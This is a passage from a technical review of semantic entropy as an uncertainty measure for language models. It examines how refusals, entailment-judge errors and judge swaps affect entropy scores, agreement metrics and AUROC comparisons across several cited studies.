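| 1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.673 | 1.228 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.325 | 2.303 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.303 | undefined |

Grouping the refusals together gives the same entropy for one refusal as for nine. A model that always refuses scores 0, which normally indicates certainty. Keeping every refusal separate raises the score as refusals increase, but only because the judge treats differences in their wording as differences in meaning. If a model repeats the same refusal word for word, the identical texts normally share a group and the score falls again.

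When an entailment judge compares a refusal such as "I don't know" with "Paris", it should give almost all its probability to the neutral label. If the matching rule ignores that label, as the one in LM-Polygraph does, the small probabilities left for entailment and contradiction would decide whether the two match. If the refusal happened to match both "Paris" and "Lyon", grouping by connected components would put all three in one group, which could hide a real disagreement.

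For most purposes, a refusal should not count as an answer, because it makes no claim about what the user asked. It is better to remove refusals before grouping and report their share next to the entropy. If four samples are refusals and six answer "Paris", the entropy is 0 and the refusal rate is 40%. Together, the two figures show that the model's answers agree but that it often declines to answer.

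Removing refusals leaves fewer answers, so the entropy becomes less reliable as the refusal rate rises. If nine of ten answers are refusals, the one that remains always gives an entropy of 0. A researcher should set a minimum number of answers and treat questions that fall below it as declined instead of giving them a low uncertainty score. The minimum matters more for models trained to abstain, like those of Tjandra and colleagues, which should refuse more often.

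The program also has to distinguish refusals from hedges. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Paris" contains an answer, but a filter that removed every response with "I'm not sure" would discard it. Checking whether the response gives any answer is safer than searching for set phrases.

Refusals also complicate marking answers as right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues mark an answer separate from the samples, and in a similar experiment that answer might be a refusal. If researchers count it as wrong when all the samples also refuse and form one group, they add a wrong answer with an entropy of 0, which lowers the AUROC. Leaving the question out avoids this but limits the result to questions the model answered. Two papers that treat refusals differently can therefore report different AUROC values for the same model and judge.

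## How well the groups match human judgment

Tests of paraphrase and negation show what kinds of pairs a judge gets wrong. To find out how often those pairs occur among real sampled answers, someone has to read the answers and decide which ones mean the same thing. Researchers have done this on a small scale, and several report accuracies above 90%. But these figures measure different things, and a judge can be right about more than 90% of pairs and still group the answers to many questions wrongly.

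### Pair accuracy and agreement between groupings

Pair accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the judge and a person both label "same" or both label "different". It doesn't require complete groups, so it is the easiest measure to collect.

The Fowlkes–Mallows index compares two complete groupings of the same answers. Let TP be the number of pairs that both the judge and the person put together, FP the number that only the judge puts together, and FN the number that only the person puts together. The index is

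FM = TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)).

This score is the geometric mean of two fractions: the fraction of the judge's merged pairs that the person also merged, and the fraction of the person's merged pairs that the judge also merged. Pairs that both kept apart don't count.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) is based on entropy instead of pairs. If we pick an answer at random and learn which of the judge's groups it belongs to, we become less uncertain about which of the person's groups it belongs to. The mutual information I is the size of that reduction, and a common way to normalize it is to divide by the average entropy of the two groupings:

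NMI = I / ((H(judge) + H(person)) / 2).

FM and NMI both equal 1 for identical groupings, except in special cases where they are undefined. The table applies all three measures to the earlier example of ten answers about Australia's capital, where seven mean Canberra and three mean Sydney.

| What the judge does | Entropy | Pair accuracy | FM | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the answers correctly | 0.61 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
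| Splits the Canberra answers 4 and 3 | 1.09 | 73% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Merges the two cities | 0 | 53% | 0.73 | 0 |
| Puts one Canberra answer with Sydney | 0.67 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Puts one Sydney answer with Canberra | 0.50 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Swaps one answer from each group | 0.61 | 64% | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The measures rank the mistakes differently. Merging the two cities scores slightly better than splitting the Canberra answers on FM, but far worse on NMI. None of the measures tracks the error in the entropy. Swapping two answers between groups gives poor scores on all three but leaves the entropy exactly right, because entropy depends only on group sizes.

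NMI also works badly for easy questions. If a person puts all ten answers in one group and the judge leaves out one, the NMI is 0, because the person's grouping has zero entropy. The FM index for the same mistake is 0.89. If both put everything in one group, the NMI is zero divided by zero. A study that averages NMI over many questions therefore needs to state how it treats questions on which all the answers agree.

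### Labelled pairs from TriviaQA and CoQA

Kuhn and colleagues checked their DeBERTa classifier by hand on 300 samples from each of two datasets. The answers came from the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, the language model they studied. The classifier agreed with the human labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA. For CoQA, the main text gives 95.5% and the appendix 95.3%. Only the lower figure is possible with 300 labels, because 286 correct verdicts give 95.3% and 287 give 95.7%. With samples of this size, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 95% on TriviaQA and from 92% to 97% on CoQA.

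The paper doesn't report how the samples were chosen or whether they included identical answers, which any judge should group together. It also gives no separate error rates for wrong splits and wrong merges.

How impressive the 95.3% figure is also depends on the share of pairs that truly match. On CoQA, the largest OPT model got 82% of questions right, so the average group counts given earlier for right and wrong answers combine to about 1.36 groups per question. At that average, at least 80% of all pairs must be in the same group, even if every question with more than one group had two groups of five. A judge that called every pair the same would therefore agree with these groups on at least 80% of randomly drawn pairs. If the labelled samples were similar, 95.3% is less impressive than it looks.

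Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "same", then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

Suppose the classifier and the person each judge 80% of the pairs to have the same meaning. Then the agreement expected by chance is E = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and an observed agreement of 95.3% gives a kappa of 0.85. If each judges 95% of the pairs to have the same meaning, E rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to 0.51. Kuhn and colleagues do not report kappa, but they released their labelled data, so others could calculate it.

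The classifier's accuracy also depends on the sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 100 of its verdicts on CoQA answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and found only 61% correct. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage that came with the question. People would struggle to label such answers too, since they have no meaning to compare. A judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on the model that writes the answers and on how the researcher samples them.

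Kuhn and colleagues marked answers as right or wrong by measuring their word overlap with a reference answer, and they also checked these marks against human ones. On 200 answers per dataset, the automatic and human marks agreed 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. On CoQA, the automatic marks were therefore less reliable than the verdicts on whether two answers match, although the two checks used different answers.

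Lamb and colleagues compared word-overlap marking with marking by mutual entailment between the answer and a reference answer. The two methods agreed on 91% of answers to TriviaQA questions. Both methods are programs, so this figure does not measure how often either matches a human. But whenever their marks differ, one must be wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 9%.

### From pair accuracy to group accuracy

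Suppose ten answers all mean the same but are all worded differently. The greedy procedure keeps them together only if the judge matches each of the other nine with the first. If each comparison is right 92.7% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of this is

0.927⁹ ≈ 0.51.

A judge that is right on almost 93% of pairs would therefore wrongly split the answers to about half of such questions. The chance of keeping all the answers together falls quickly as the number of answers grows:

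| Accuracy per comparison | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (CoQA at temperature 1.5) | 14% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 92.7% (TriviaQA) | 74% | 51% | 24% |
| 95.3% (CoQA) | 82% | 65% | 40% |
| 99% | 96% | 91% | 83% |

To keep ten answers together for 95% of such questions, the judge would need to be right in 99.4% of comparisons.

The most common mistake is to split a single answer from the rest, which gives groups of nine and one and an entropy of 0.33 instead of 0. The entropy is the same when the model really gives one different answer in ten. At 92.7%, the greedy procedure gives these questions an average entropy of 0.19 over all possible outcomes.

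Some corrections for small samples increase the error from a wrong split. McCabe and colleagues discuss estimators borrowed from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of groups with a single answer and n is the number of answers. If the judge wrongly separates one of ten answers from the rest, the estimated coverage is 0.9, which suggests that the sample has missed some meanings. The Chao–Shen estimator uses this coverage to raise the entropy estimate from 0.33 to 0.53. The correction is reasonable when the lone answer has a different meaning, but after a wrong split it adds to the judge's error.

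Wrong merges also accumulate. If ten answers all have different meanings, the procedure makes 45 comparisons, and at 92.7% accuracy the judge gets all of them right for only 3% of questions. But a single wrong merge matters less here, because it lowers the entropy from 2.30 to 2.16, which still indicates high uncertainty.

The 51% figure also depends on the judge being equally accurate on matching and non-matching pairs. Suppose that 60% of the labelled pairs truly match and overall accuracy is still 92.7%. If every error is a missed match, the judge recognises only 88% of true matches and keeps all ten answers together for 31% of questions. If every error is a false match, the judge never misses a true match, and the ten answers always stay together.

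### How errors cluster

Real comparisons are not independent, because identical texts receive the same verdict. Only differently worded answers add chances for error. If the ten answers contain only three distinct texts, the judge has to get two comparisons right, and the chance of that rises to 0.927² ≈ 86%. Short answers to trivia questions often repeat word for word, so 51% is probably too low for them. It is more realistic for full sentences, which vary more.

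Errors also cluster by question. Suppose the judge is right in 99% of comparisons on four fifths of questions and in 67.5% on the rest, perhaps because those answers contain dates or technical terms. Its overall accuracy is still 92.7%, but it now keeps all ten answers together for

0.8 × 0.99⁹ + 0.2 × 0.675⁹ ≈ 74%

of questions. In the extreme case, the judge gets either all nine comparisons right or all nine wrong, and the share reaches 92.7%. This could happen if every error came from an oddly worded first answer.

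Clustering therefore reduces the number of questions with a wrong split, but it makes the remaining errors larger. In the example above, when the judge is right in only 67.5% of comparisons, it leaves all ten answers together 3% of the time. An audit that labels one pair from each of many questions can't reveal this pattern, because it never includes two pairs from the same question. Labelling every pair for fewer questions would reveal it, but would give a less precise estimate of overall accuracy.

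### An audit of complete groups

Lamb and colleagues checked whole groups of answers rather than individual pairs. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate ten answers to each of 100 randomly chosen questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge, an NLI classifier, grouped the answers. Lamb and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 whether each group contained only equivalent answers and whether different groups had distinct meanings, and reviewed its judgments by hand. They report an accuracy of 94%. Most errors came from wrongly separating answers that conveyed the same lack of information, such as long refusals.

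This check is closer to what semantic entropy needs, because it covers both wrong merges and wrong splits in the final groups. But the paper doesn't specify whether the 94% refers to questions, in which case the grouping was entirely right for 94 of them, or to groups, in which case it may have been entirely right for fewer questions. With three groups per question and independent errors, for example, the grouping would be entirely right for 0.94³ ≈ 83% of questions.

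Both figures are well above 51%, and there are several possible reasons. Their prompts contained worked examples that encouraged short answers, so many answers may have been identical. The classifier was larger than the one Kuhn and colleagues used, and errors may have clustered in a few questions. The audit may also have missed some errors, because people who see a plausible verdict before forming their own tend to accept it. Having people group the answers before seeing any automatic verdict would have avoided this.

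The description of the audit doesn't give the sampling temperature either. This matters because Lamb and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature separately for each model and dataset. For Llama on Natural Questions, they selected values from 1.47 to 2.00, depending on the confidence measure. Llama may still write sensible answers at temperatures where OPT wrote nonsense, but the answers vary more, so the judge has more wordings to compare. An audit at 0.5 or 1 would not establish that the judge is equally accurate at 2.

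Removing refusals before grouping would avoid most of the errors in this audit. The error rate could then be well below 6%, although 100 questions are too few to estimate it precisely.

### A figure cited for the wrong kind of judge

Matta and colleagues cite the 94% in support of a different method, in which a prompted language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, groups 16 answers to each question. In an appendix on the method's limits, they acknowledge that it can split or merge answers wrongly, but argue that grouping with a language model is highly reliable on factual questions. As evidence, they cite Lamb and colleagues for an accuracy of about 94% in audits of "LLM-judge clustering pipelines". However, that audit examined groups formed by DeBERTa, an NLI classifier, and involved a language model only in checking them.

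The difference matters because the two judges do different tasks. The classifier labels entailment between two answers. Qwen receives the question, one answer and a list of the short labels it has assigned so far, and either picks one of those labels or writes a new one, so it never tests whether one answer entails another. Its prompt also includes an instruction to return "Unknown" when an answer amounts to "I don't know", which should prevent most of the errors that Lamb and colleagues found.

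However, this method can introduce other errors. If the first answer is labelled "1969", for example, the judge may put both "July 1969" and "May 1969" under it. The cited audit covered DeBERTa's groups, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether the method is more than 94% accurate, though it may well be. Checking this would require people to group the answers that Qwen labelled.

### An audit of merged pairs only

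*Anchor and Check* reports a narrower check, in which 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. This estimates how many of the judge's matches are false, but not how many true matches the judge misses. A judge that merged only identical answers would do very well on this test while splitting every paraphrase. With 200 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 13%. The 8% counts only clear errors, so including doubtful cases could raise it.

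An error rate of 8% among merged pairs can also mean that a much larger share of groups contain an error. A group of m answers has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and one misplaced answer makes m − 1 of them wrong, or 2/m of the total. If every group had ten answers and each faulty group had one misplaced answer, 20% of the pairs in each faulty group would be wrong, so 40% of the groups would have to be faulty to produce the 8% rate. If every group had two answers, only 8% of the groups would be faulty.

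The audits differ too much to rank the judges:

| Audit | What was checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, TriviaQA | 300 samples labelled for same meaning | 92.7% correct |
| Kuhn and colleagues, CoQA | 300 samples labelled for same meaning | 95.3% correct |
| Kuhn and colleagues, CoQA at temperature 1.5 | 100 verdicts | 61% correct |
| Lamb and colleagues, Natural Questions | groups for 100 questions | 94% correct |
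| *Anchor and Check* | 200 merged pairs | 8% clearly wrong |

### How far people agree with one another

These percentages treat the human verdict as correct, but people make mistakes and sometimes disagree about what counts as the same answer. Random labelling errors usually lower a judge's measured accuracy. If a person mislabels 3% of pairs at random, a judge with a true accuracy of 95.4% will agree with that person on only 92.7% of pairs. If the person tends to make the same mistakes as the judge, the measured accuracy can be too high. Kuhn and colleagues do not report how many people labelled their samples or how much they agreed, so readers can't tell how much of the 7.3% disagreement on TriviaQA came from the classifier's errors.

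Disagreement among annotators limits how well any judge can match them. If a share q of annotators call a pair the same and the rest call it different, a judge does best by giving the majority verdict, which agrees with a randomly chosen annotator with probability max(q, 1 − q). The average of this probability over all pairs is the highest agreement with individual annotators that any judge can reach. For example, if people agree unanimously on 90% of pairs and split evenly on the other 10%, the limit is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

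Entailment labels show how much disagreement among annotators can limit a judge's agreement with them. When Williams, Nangia and Bowman built MNLI, they collected five labels for each of the pairs they used for testing, and an individual label matched the majority label 88.7% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority label would therefore agree with a single annotator on about 89% of labels. This limit doesn't apply directly to grouping. Some annotators disagree only about whether a pair is neutral or a contradiction, and the strict rule rejects the pair in either case. But the strict rule also needs a label in each direction, which gives annotators two chances to disagree. Answers to a shared question may also be easier to judge as the same or different than MNLI pairs, which don't share a question.

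Adding annotators can reduce random mistakes, but it can't resolve disagreements over cases the instructions don't cover. One person may group "1998" with "1 October 1998" while another separates them. Both choices are reasonable, but a judge that follows one convention will appear to make errors when compared with a person who follows the other. For a fair comparison, annotators and the judge must apply the same rules about whether extra detail, hedges and refusals put answers in different groups.

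Agreement between people is also a benchmark for complete groupings. Two or more people can group the same ten answers independently, without seeing the judge's groups. A researcher can then calculate the Fowlkes–Mallows index between each pair of people and between each person and the judge. If two people score 0.85 with each other, a judge that scores 0.85 with both agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. If the two people score 0.98 with each other, a judge that scores 0.85 with both is making mistakes that people rarely make.

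## What changes when the judge is swapped

A researcher who has stored the sampled answers can swap the entailment judge and keep everything else the same. The swap can change the entropy of a single question, move questions across a fixed threshold, and change the ranking of uncertainty methods by AUROC. Most published tests report only one of these effects, and a small change in one does not rule out a large change in another.

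### Why AUROC can miss a change

Suppose a model answers four questions ten times each and gets the first two right. The new judge is slightly stricter than the original, so it separates one more answer from a largest group for each question.

| Question | Model is | Groups, original judge | Entropy | Groups, new judge | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10 | 0 | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | right | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
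| 3 | wrong | 7, 3 | 0.61 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | wrong | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.94 |

Swapping the judge raises every entropy by at least 0.25, but both wrong answers still score higher than both right ones, so the AUROC is 1 with either judge. However, a user who rejects answers with entropy above 0.5 would reject only the two wrong answers with the original judge, and would also reject a right answer with the new one.

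A swap reverses the order of a right and a wrong answer only if it raises the right answer's entropy, relative to the wrong one's, by more than the original gap between them. AUROC therefore falls when the new judge's extra splits occur mainly on questions the model gets right, while splits spread evenly over all questions mostly cancel out. AUROC can even rise if the judge wrongly splits answers mainly on questions the model gets wrong.

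How swapping the judge affects a ranking of methods depends on which methods use it. Two methods that use the same groups will often gain or lose together, so the gap between them may remain even when both scores change. A method that doesn't use a judge keeps its score, so the methods that do can move above or below it.

### Small changes in AUROC

Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers with both DeBERTa and general language models. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* cites their work as evidence that switching between ready-made judges brings limited improvement. The paper argues that the available judges are all poorly suited to the task, so replacing one with another cannot help much. The limited improvement could also mean that the choice of judge hardly matters, or it could result from the answer format. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief but complete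 sentence, which leaves few pairs of very unequal length on which judges might differ.

A more recent swap involves agents, language models that carry out a task through a series of tool calls and messages. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran each task once at temperature 0 and three more times at 0.7. For one of their measures, a language model reads two complete transcripts and decides whether both runs reached the same outcome. The agent's confidence score is the share of the three extra runs that match the first. This judge compares outcomes instead of checking entailment, but the score still depends on which runs it judges to be the same.

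When they replaced the judge, gemini-flash-lite, with the larger gemini-flash, the two models agreed on 91% of pairs and the AUROC moved by at most 0.062. If the disagreements were independent, the share of tasks with at least one changed verdict would be

1 − 0.91³ ≈ 25%.

Each changed verdict moves a task's score by a third, unless an opposite change on the same task cancels it. So roughly a quarter of the scores could change substantially while the AUROC changed only modestly.

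A shift of 0.062 could still reorder two methods with similar results. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude from the swap that their findings for this measure on the airline dataset are robust, but the dataset has only 50 tasks, and they warn against reading much into small differences there. The judges could also agree and both be wrong. A separate check compared gemini-flash-lite's judgments on 1,365 pairs with the final state of each task's database. It found that 88% of the matches the model reported were real, and that the model caught 93% of the real matches.

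### Cases that cross a threshold

Min and colleagues did not have labels for right and wrong, so they measured a judge swap by the cases their audit flagged as suspiciously uniform and at odds with other models. They reran it with three other judges in place of GPT-4o-mini:

| Judge | Cases flagged | GPT-4o-mini cases reported as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17 | 0 |
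| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14 | 3 |

The audit covers 1,800 combinations of model and prompt (five models, 360 prompts). Losing two or three cases is a tiny change on that scale, but it removes 12% to 18% of the list a reviewer would receive.

Min and colleagues describe the missed cases as borderline, which is hard to reconcile with the scores those cases received when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Both small judges missed a case in which Mistral-7B answered that no philosophical argument supports uncertainty about vaccination. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this case had an entropy of 0, Mistral-7B's answer disagreed with those of all four other models, and the case received the maximum suspicion score of 100. The other case that both small judges missed, about the pricing of Tesla's cars, had scored 90.

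Counts alone can also hide a change in which cases are flagged. According to the text, Llama-3.2-3B lost some climate cases and flagged different ones instead. This contradicts the reported overlap of 82%, which is 14 out of 17 and would mean that all 14 of its cases were also on the original list.

The audit uses the judge both to group each model's six answers and to compare the main answers of different models, so the experiment does not isolate the effect on grouping. Min and colleagues traced the misses to the comparison between models. The smaller judges often labelled a pair neutral where GPT-4o-mini had found a contradiction, which reduced the measured disagreement. A case needs disagreement from at least 60% of the other models, or three out of four, so a case with exactly three drops out if the new judge no longer counts one of them as disagreeing.

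Changing the threshold had about as much effect as changing the judge. The 17 cases match the earlier total for an entropy threshold of 0.5. The stated threshold of 0.3 would remove three of them, the same number that the weakest judge missed.

In Tjandra and colleagues' study, the judge affects what a model learns. They sampled ten answers to each training question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and calculated the semantic entropy. If the entropy exceeded a threshold, they trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, they trained it to repeat the answer it had given at a temperature of 0.1. They did this once with DeBERTa as the judge and once with Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

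With a wrong split, the model can then learn to decline a question it should answer. In the earlier example, seven answers naming Canberra and three naming Sydney have an entropy of 0.61, or 1.09 if the judge splits the Canberra answers. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would learn to answer the question without the split and to decline it with the split.

Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 for each judge and kept the threshold that worked best on validation questions. This tuning is reasonable, but it makes the comparison less sensitive to a swap, because a higher threshold can compensate for a judge that gives higher entropies throughout. A user who replaced the judge and kept the old threshold could see a much larger change.

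They selected thresholds by a measure called the accuracy-engagement distance, which penalises both wrong answers and answers the model fails to give. With D questions, C right answers and I wrong ones, it is

√((I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)),

where lower is better. Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines the rest, for a distance of 0.32. If extra splits lead it to decline 60 more questions that it would have got right and 20 that it would have got wrong, the distance rises to 0.38. The model then makes fewer errors, but the measure counts the lost right answers more heavily.

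### Comparisons between methods

*Anchor and Check* tested whether changing the judge alters the comparison between methods. Its main method keeps the answer a model gives at temperature 0 and compares it with one or two further answers, obtained with another prompt or from another model. The paper compares this method with semantic entropy. Both methods use exact matching to decide whether short answers agree, after removing differences in case, punctuation and articles.

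Replacing exact matching with a small NLI model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method on TriviaQA and NQ-Open by 1.1 to 2.6 points, but the gaps between methods hardly changed. Under either judge, the paper's own method with three answers scored 2.3 points higher than semantic entropy with ten samples, and no gap over the full set of tasks changed by more than 0.4 points.

Part of this stability comes from averaging. The swap affected only two of the six tasks, since the others have numbers or option letters as answers. A change of 0.4 points in the overall average could come from a change of 1.2 points on the two affected tasks. That is still small, but comparable to some of the gaps between methods in the paper.

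The same wrong merge can also affect the methods differently. If the judge wrongly merges two of ten sampled answers, the entropy changes, but the check against a fixed answer changes only if that answer is in the merged pair. The audit of merged pairs found clear errors, but the paper does not measure how much they affected each method.

For short answers, drawing some of the samples from a second model helped more than this change of judge. It raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 4.0 points with three samples, 2.8 with five and 1.7 with ten.

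### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* reports much larger changes. It replaces the NLI classifier with a judge trained for the task, an encoder that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder takes the question together with one answer, averages its internal representations of all the tokens, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. Two answers match if their similarity, the inner product of their vectors, exceeds 0.5.

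The researchers trained the encoder as follows:

1. Sample ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 3,160 questions from NQ-Open.
2. Have Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct mark every answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.
3. Keep the 1,720 questions that have at least two right answers and one wrong one.
4. For each question, draw two right answers and a wrong one at random, with a new draw in each pass through the data.
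5. Adjust the encoder so that the two right answers become more similar to each other and less similar to the wrong one.

For one of the right answers, a, the other right answer, r, and the wrong answer, w, the training loss is

max(0, s(a, w) − s(a, r) + 0.2),

where s is the similarity. If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the wrong one has a similarity of 0.8 to a, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2.

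Training the encoder helped most when it included wrong answers to the same question. On a related measure that uses the similarities directly, the encoder's average AUROC was 0.679 before training. Training only on pairs of right answers lowered it to 0.650, while adding wrong answers to other questions raised it to 0.705. Adding wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. An encoder can separate answers to different questions by topic, but to separate "Paris" from "Madrid" as answers to the same question, it has to distinguish between the cities.

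Training and testing the encoder without the question had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742. The choice of starting encoder also made little difference, with averages ranging from 0.750 to 0.759 across six encoders.

This judge is trained to treat all right answers to a question as equivalent, rather than to test entailment. This avoids many wrong splits caused by extra detail, but it fails when a question has several right answers. For example, "The Seine" and "the Loire" both answer "Name a river in France", but a model that alternates between them is giving different answers.

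The training also never compares two wrong answers. The researchers give one example to show that the encoder can still match them, in which two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.980, compared with 0.975 for two sentences naming Paris. This shows that wrong answers can match when they agree, but it doesn't show that the encoder separates "Madrid" from "Rome", which it must do for a guessing model's answers to have high entropy.

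### Results of replacing the NLI classifier

The tests cover three language models on three text datasets and three vision-language models on three datasets of questions about images, for a total of 18 combinations of model and dataset. None of these models or datasets was used to train the encoder. For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers at temperature 1 and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to mark a separate answer as right or wrong.

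Averaged over the 18 combinations, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 with a DeBERTa classifier to 0.726 with the trained encoder. It rose in every combination, by an average of 0.18 on the text datasets and 0.05 on the image datasets.

The paper's headline result is an improvement in 120 of 126 comparisons, but not all of these replace an entailment judge:

| What the encoder replaces | Comparisons | Improved |
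|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 72 | 69 |
| Other text representations | 36 | 36 |
| Equal weighting of tokens | 18 | 15 |

The comparisons also overlap heavily. For example, the two formulas for semantic entropy use the same groups and give almost identical results. The findings are therefore better read as a consistent gain over 18 sets of answers than as 120 separate successes.

Calibration did not always improve when ranking did. The researchers converted each score into a confidence, using a function fitted on separate data, and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. For semantic entropy, this error fell from about 0.19 to 0.14. For one version of kernel language entropy, a measure that uses graded similarities without forming groups, the AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.756, but the calibration error stayed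 between 0.14 and 0.15.

Changing the threshold for a match affects the results almost as much as changing the judge. With the discrete version of semantic entropy, the trained encoder had an AUROC of 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7, compared with 0.612 for the NLI classifier. The researchers kept 0.5 because choosing the best value on the test data would have made the comparison unfair.

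The results are this sensitive to the threshold because the training loss depends only on the gap between two similarities, so 0.5 has no special meaning. For example, the loss is zero when a pair that should be merged has a similarity of 0.95 and one that should not has 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 merges both. The better results at stricter thresholds suggest that the encoder merges too many answers at 0.5, whereas the NLI classifier's main fault on these answers is probably splitting too many. In the tests of altered facts described earlier, the trained encoder's mean similarity was 0.45, just below the threshold.

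### Semantic entropy overtakes token entropy

Token entropy is a useful comparison because it stays the same when the judge is swapped. It averages the entropy of the model's next-token distribution across the positions in a single answer, so it needs no judge to group answers.

| Dataset | Token entropy | Semantic entropy, NLI | Semantic entropy, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.577 | 0.840 |
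| WebQuestions | 0.589 | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| ADVQA (images) | 0.608 | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.733 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.640 | 0.610 | 0.726 |

On TriviaQA, grouping 20 answers by meaning works worse than looking at the token probabilities of a single answer if the judge is the NLI classifier, but much better if the judge is the trained encoder. The order also reverses on WebQuestions, and on both datasets this happens for all three language models.

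On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, token entropy still does better on average, but the result varies by model. Semantic entropy overtakes it for Phi-3.5-mini (0.726 against 0.704), falls just short for Mistral-7B (0.722 against 0.725), and remains well behind for Qwen2.5-7B (0.726 against 0.785). The gap for Qwen is uncertain because its intervals are roughly three to four times as wide as those for the other two models.

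The methods rank in the same order on ADVQA and OKVQA with either judge. The order changes on VizWiz, but token entropy leads semantic entropy by only 0.001 with the NLI classifier, so the change means little.

Methods that share a judge keep more of their original ranking when it is swapped. Kernel language entropy beats semantic entropy by 0.067 to 0.072 on average with the NLI classifier, depending on the version, but by only 0.030 with the trained encoder. Some of its original advantage may therefore have come from being less sensitive to the classifier's mistakes.

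When a paper changes both the method and the judge, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from each. Moving from semantic entropy with the NLI classifier to one version of kernel language entropy with the trained encoder raises the AUROC by 0.146. The judge accounts for 0.116 of this gain and the method for 0.030 if we change the judge first, but 0.079 and 0.067 if we change the method first. Reporting all four combinations of method and judge avoids having to choose between these two splits.

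### Why the original scores were so low

The NLI results in this experiment are unusually weak. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy, and Tong and colleagues reported 0.817 with the usual grouping. The answering models differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the 0.577 here is far below both. The trained encoder's 0.840 is close to what others have achieved with ordinary classifiers.

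The answer format may explain much of the gap. The prompts in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* leave answer length open, so the same model may reply with a name, a sentence or a paragraph. The strict rule splits answers that differ in detail. If the rule put all 20 answers to every question in separate groups, every question would have the same entropy, ln 20 ≈ 3.00 under the discrete formula, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

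For Phi-3.5-mini on WebQuestions, semantic entropy with the NLI classifier had an AUROC of 0.436 ± 0.025 (95% interval). Ties cannot explain an AUROC below 0.5, so right answers must have tended to get higher entropy than wrong ones. One possible cause is that the model adds more detail, and more varied detail, when it knows the subject. The classifier would then split the right answers more often.

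The experiment does not include several simpler remedies. Asking for one brief sentence would reduce the variation in length, and the lenient rule would accept many pairs that differ only in detail. A prompted judge could be told to ignore anything the question did not ask for, as in the prompt by Liao and colleagues. Any of these might recover part of the gain without training a new model.

The weakness still matters in practice because people do ask questions without specifying a format. The experiment gives good evidence that a strict NLI judge can fail badly on unconstrained answers, but weaker evidence that it needs replacing when the answers are short. The paper is a recent preprint, and the researchers plan to release the code and trained encoder only after it is accepted.

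### Errors shared by grouping and marking

AUROC depends on both the uncertainty scores and the labels that mark each answer right or wrong. Labelling errors that are unrelated to the scores usually pull a useful method's AUROC towards 0.5, but if the same property of an answer causes errors in both the labels and the scores, AUROC can move in either direction. In 2025, Santilli and colleagues proved that such shared biases distort AUROC rankings, and confirmed this in experiments where the labelling methods and uncertainty scores both depended on answer length.

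Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. For 30 of these questions, 18 answered correctly and 12 wrongly, its sampled answers are long and varied. A judge that cannot match long answers puts each of them in its own group, so these 30 questions have high entropy and the other 70 have low entropy. Entropy is then high for 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it cannot help find errors, and its true AUROC is 0.5.

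Now suppose the same judge marks the answers by comparing them with short reference answers. It marks the 18 long right answers as wrong. There are now 58 answers marked wrong, of which 30 have a high entropy, and 42 marked right, all with a low entropy. The measured AUROC is

30/58 + ½ × 28/58 ≈ 0.76.

A second method may have a true AUROC of 0.70 and be unaffected by length. It ranks the 40 genuine errors as well as before, but it cannot distinguish the 18 wrongly marked answers from the other right ones. Its measured AUROC is therefore

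40/58 × 0.70 + 18/58 × 0.50 ≈ 0.64.

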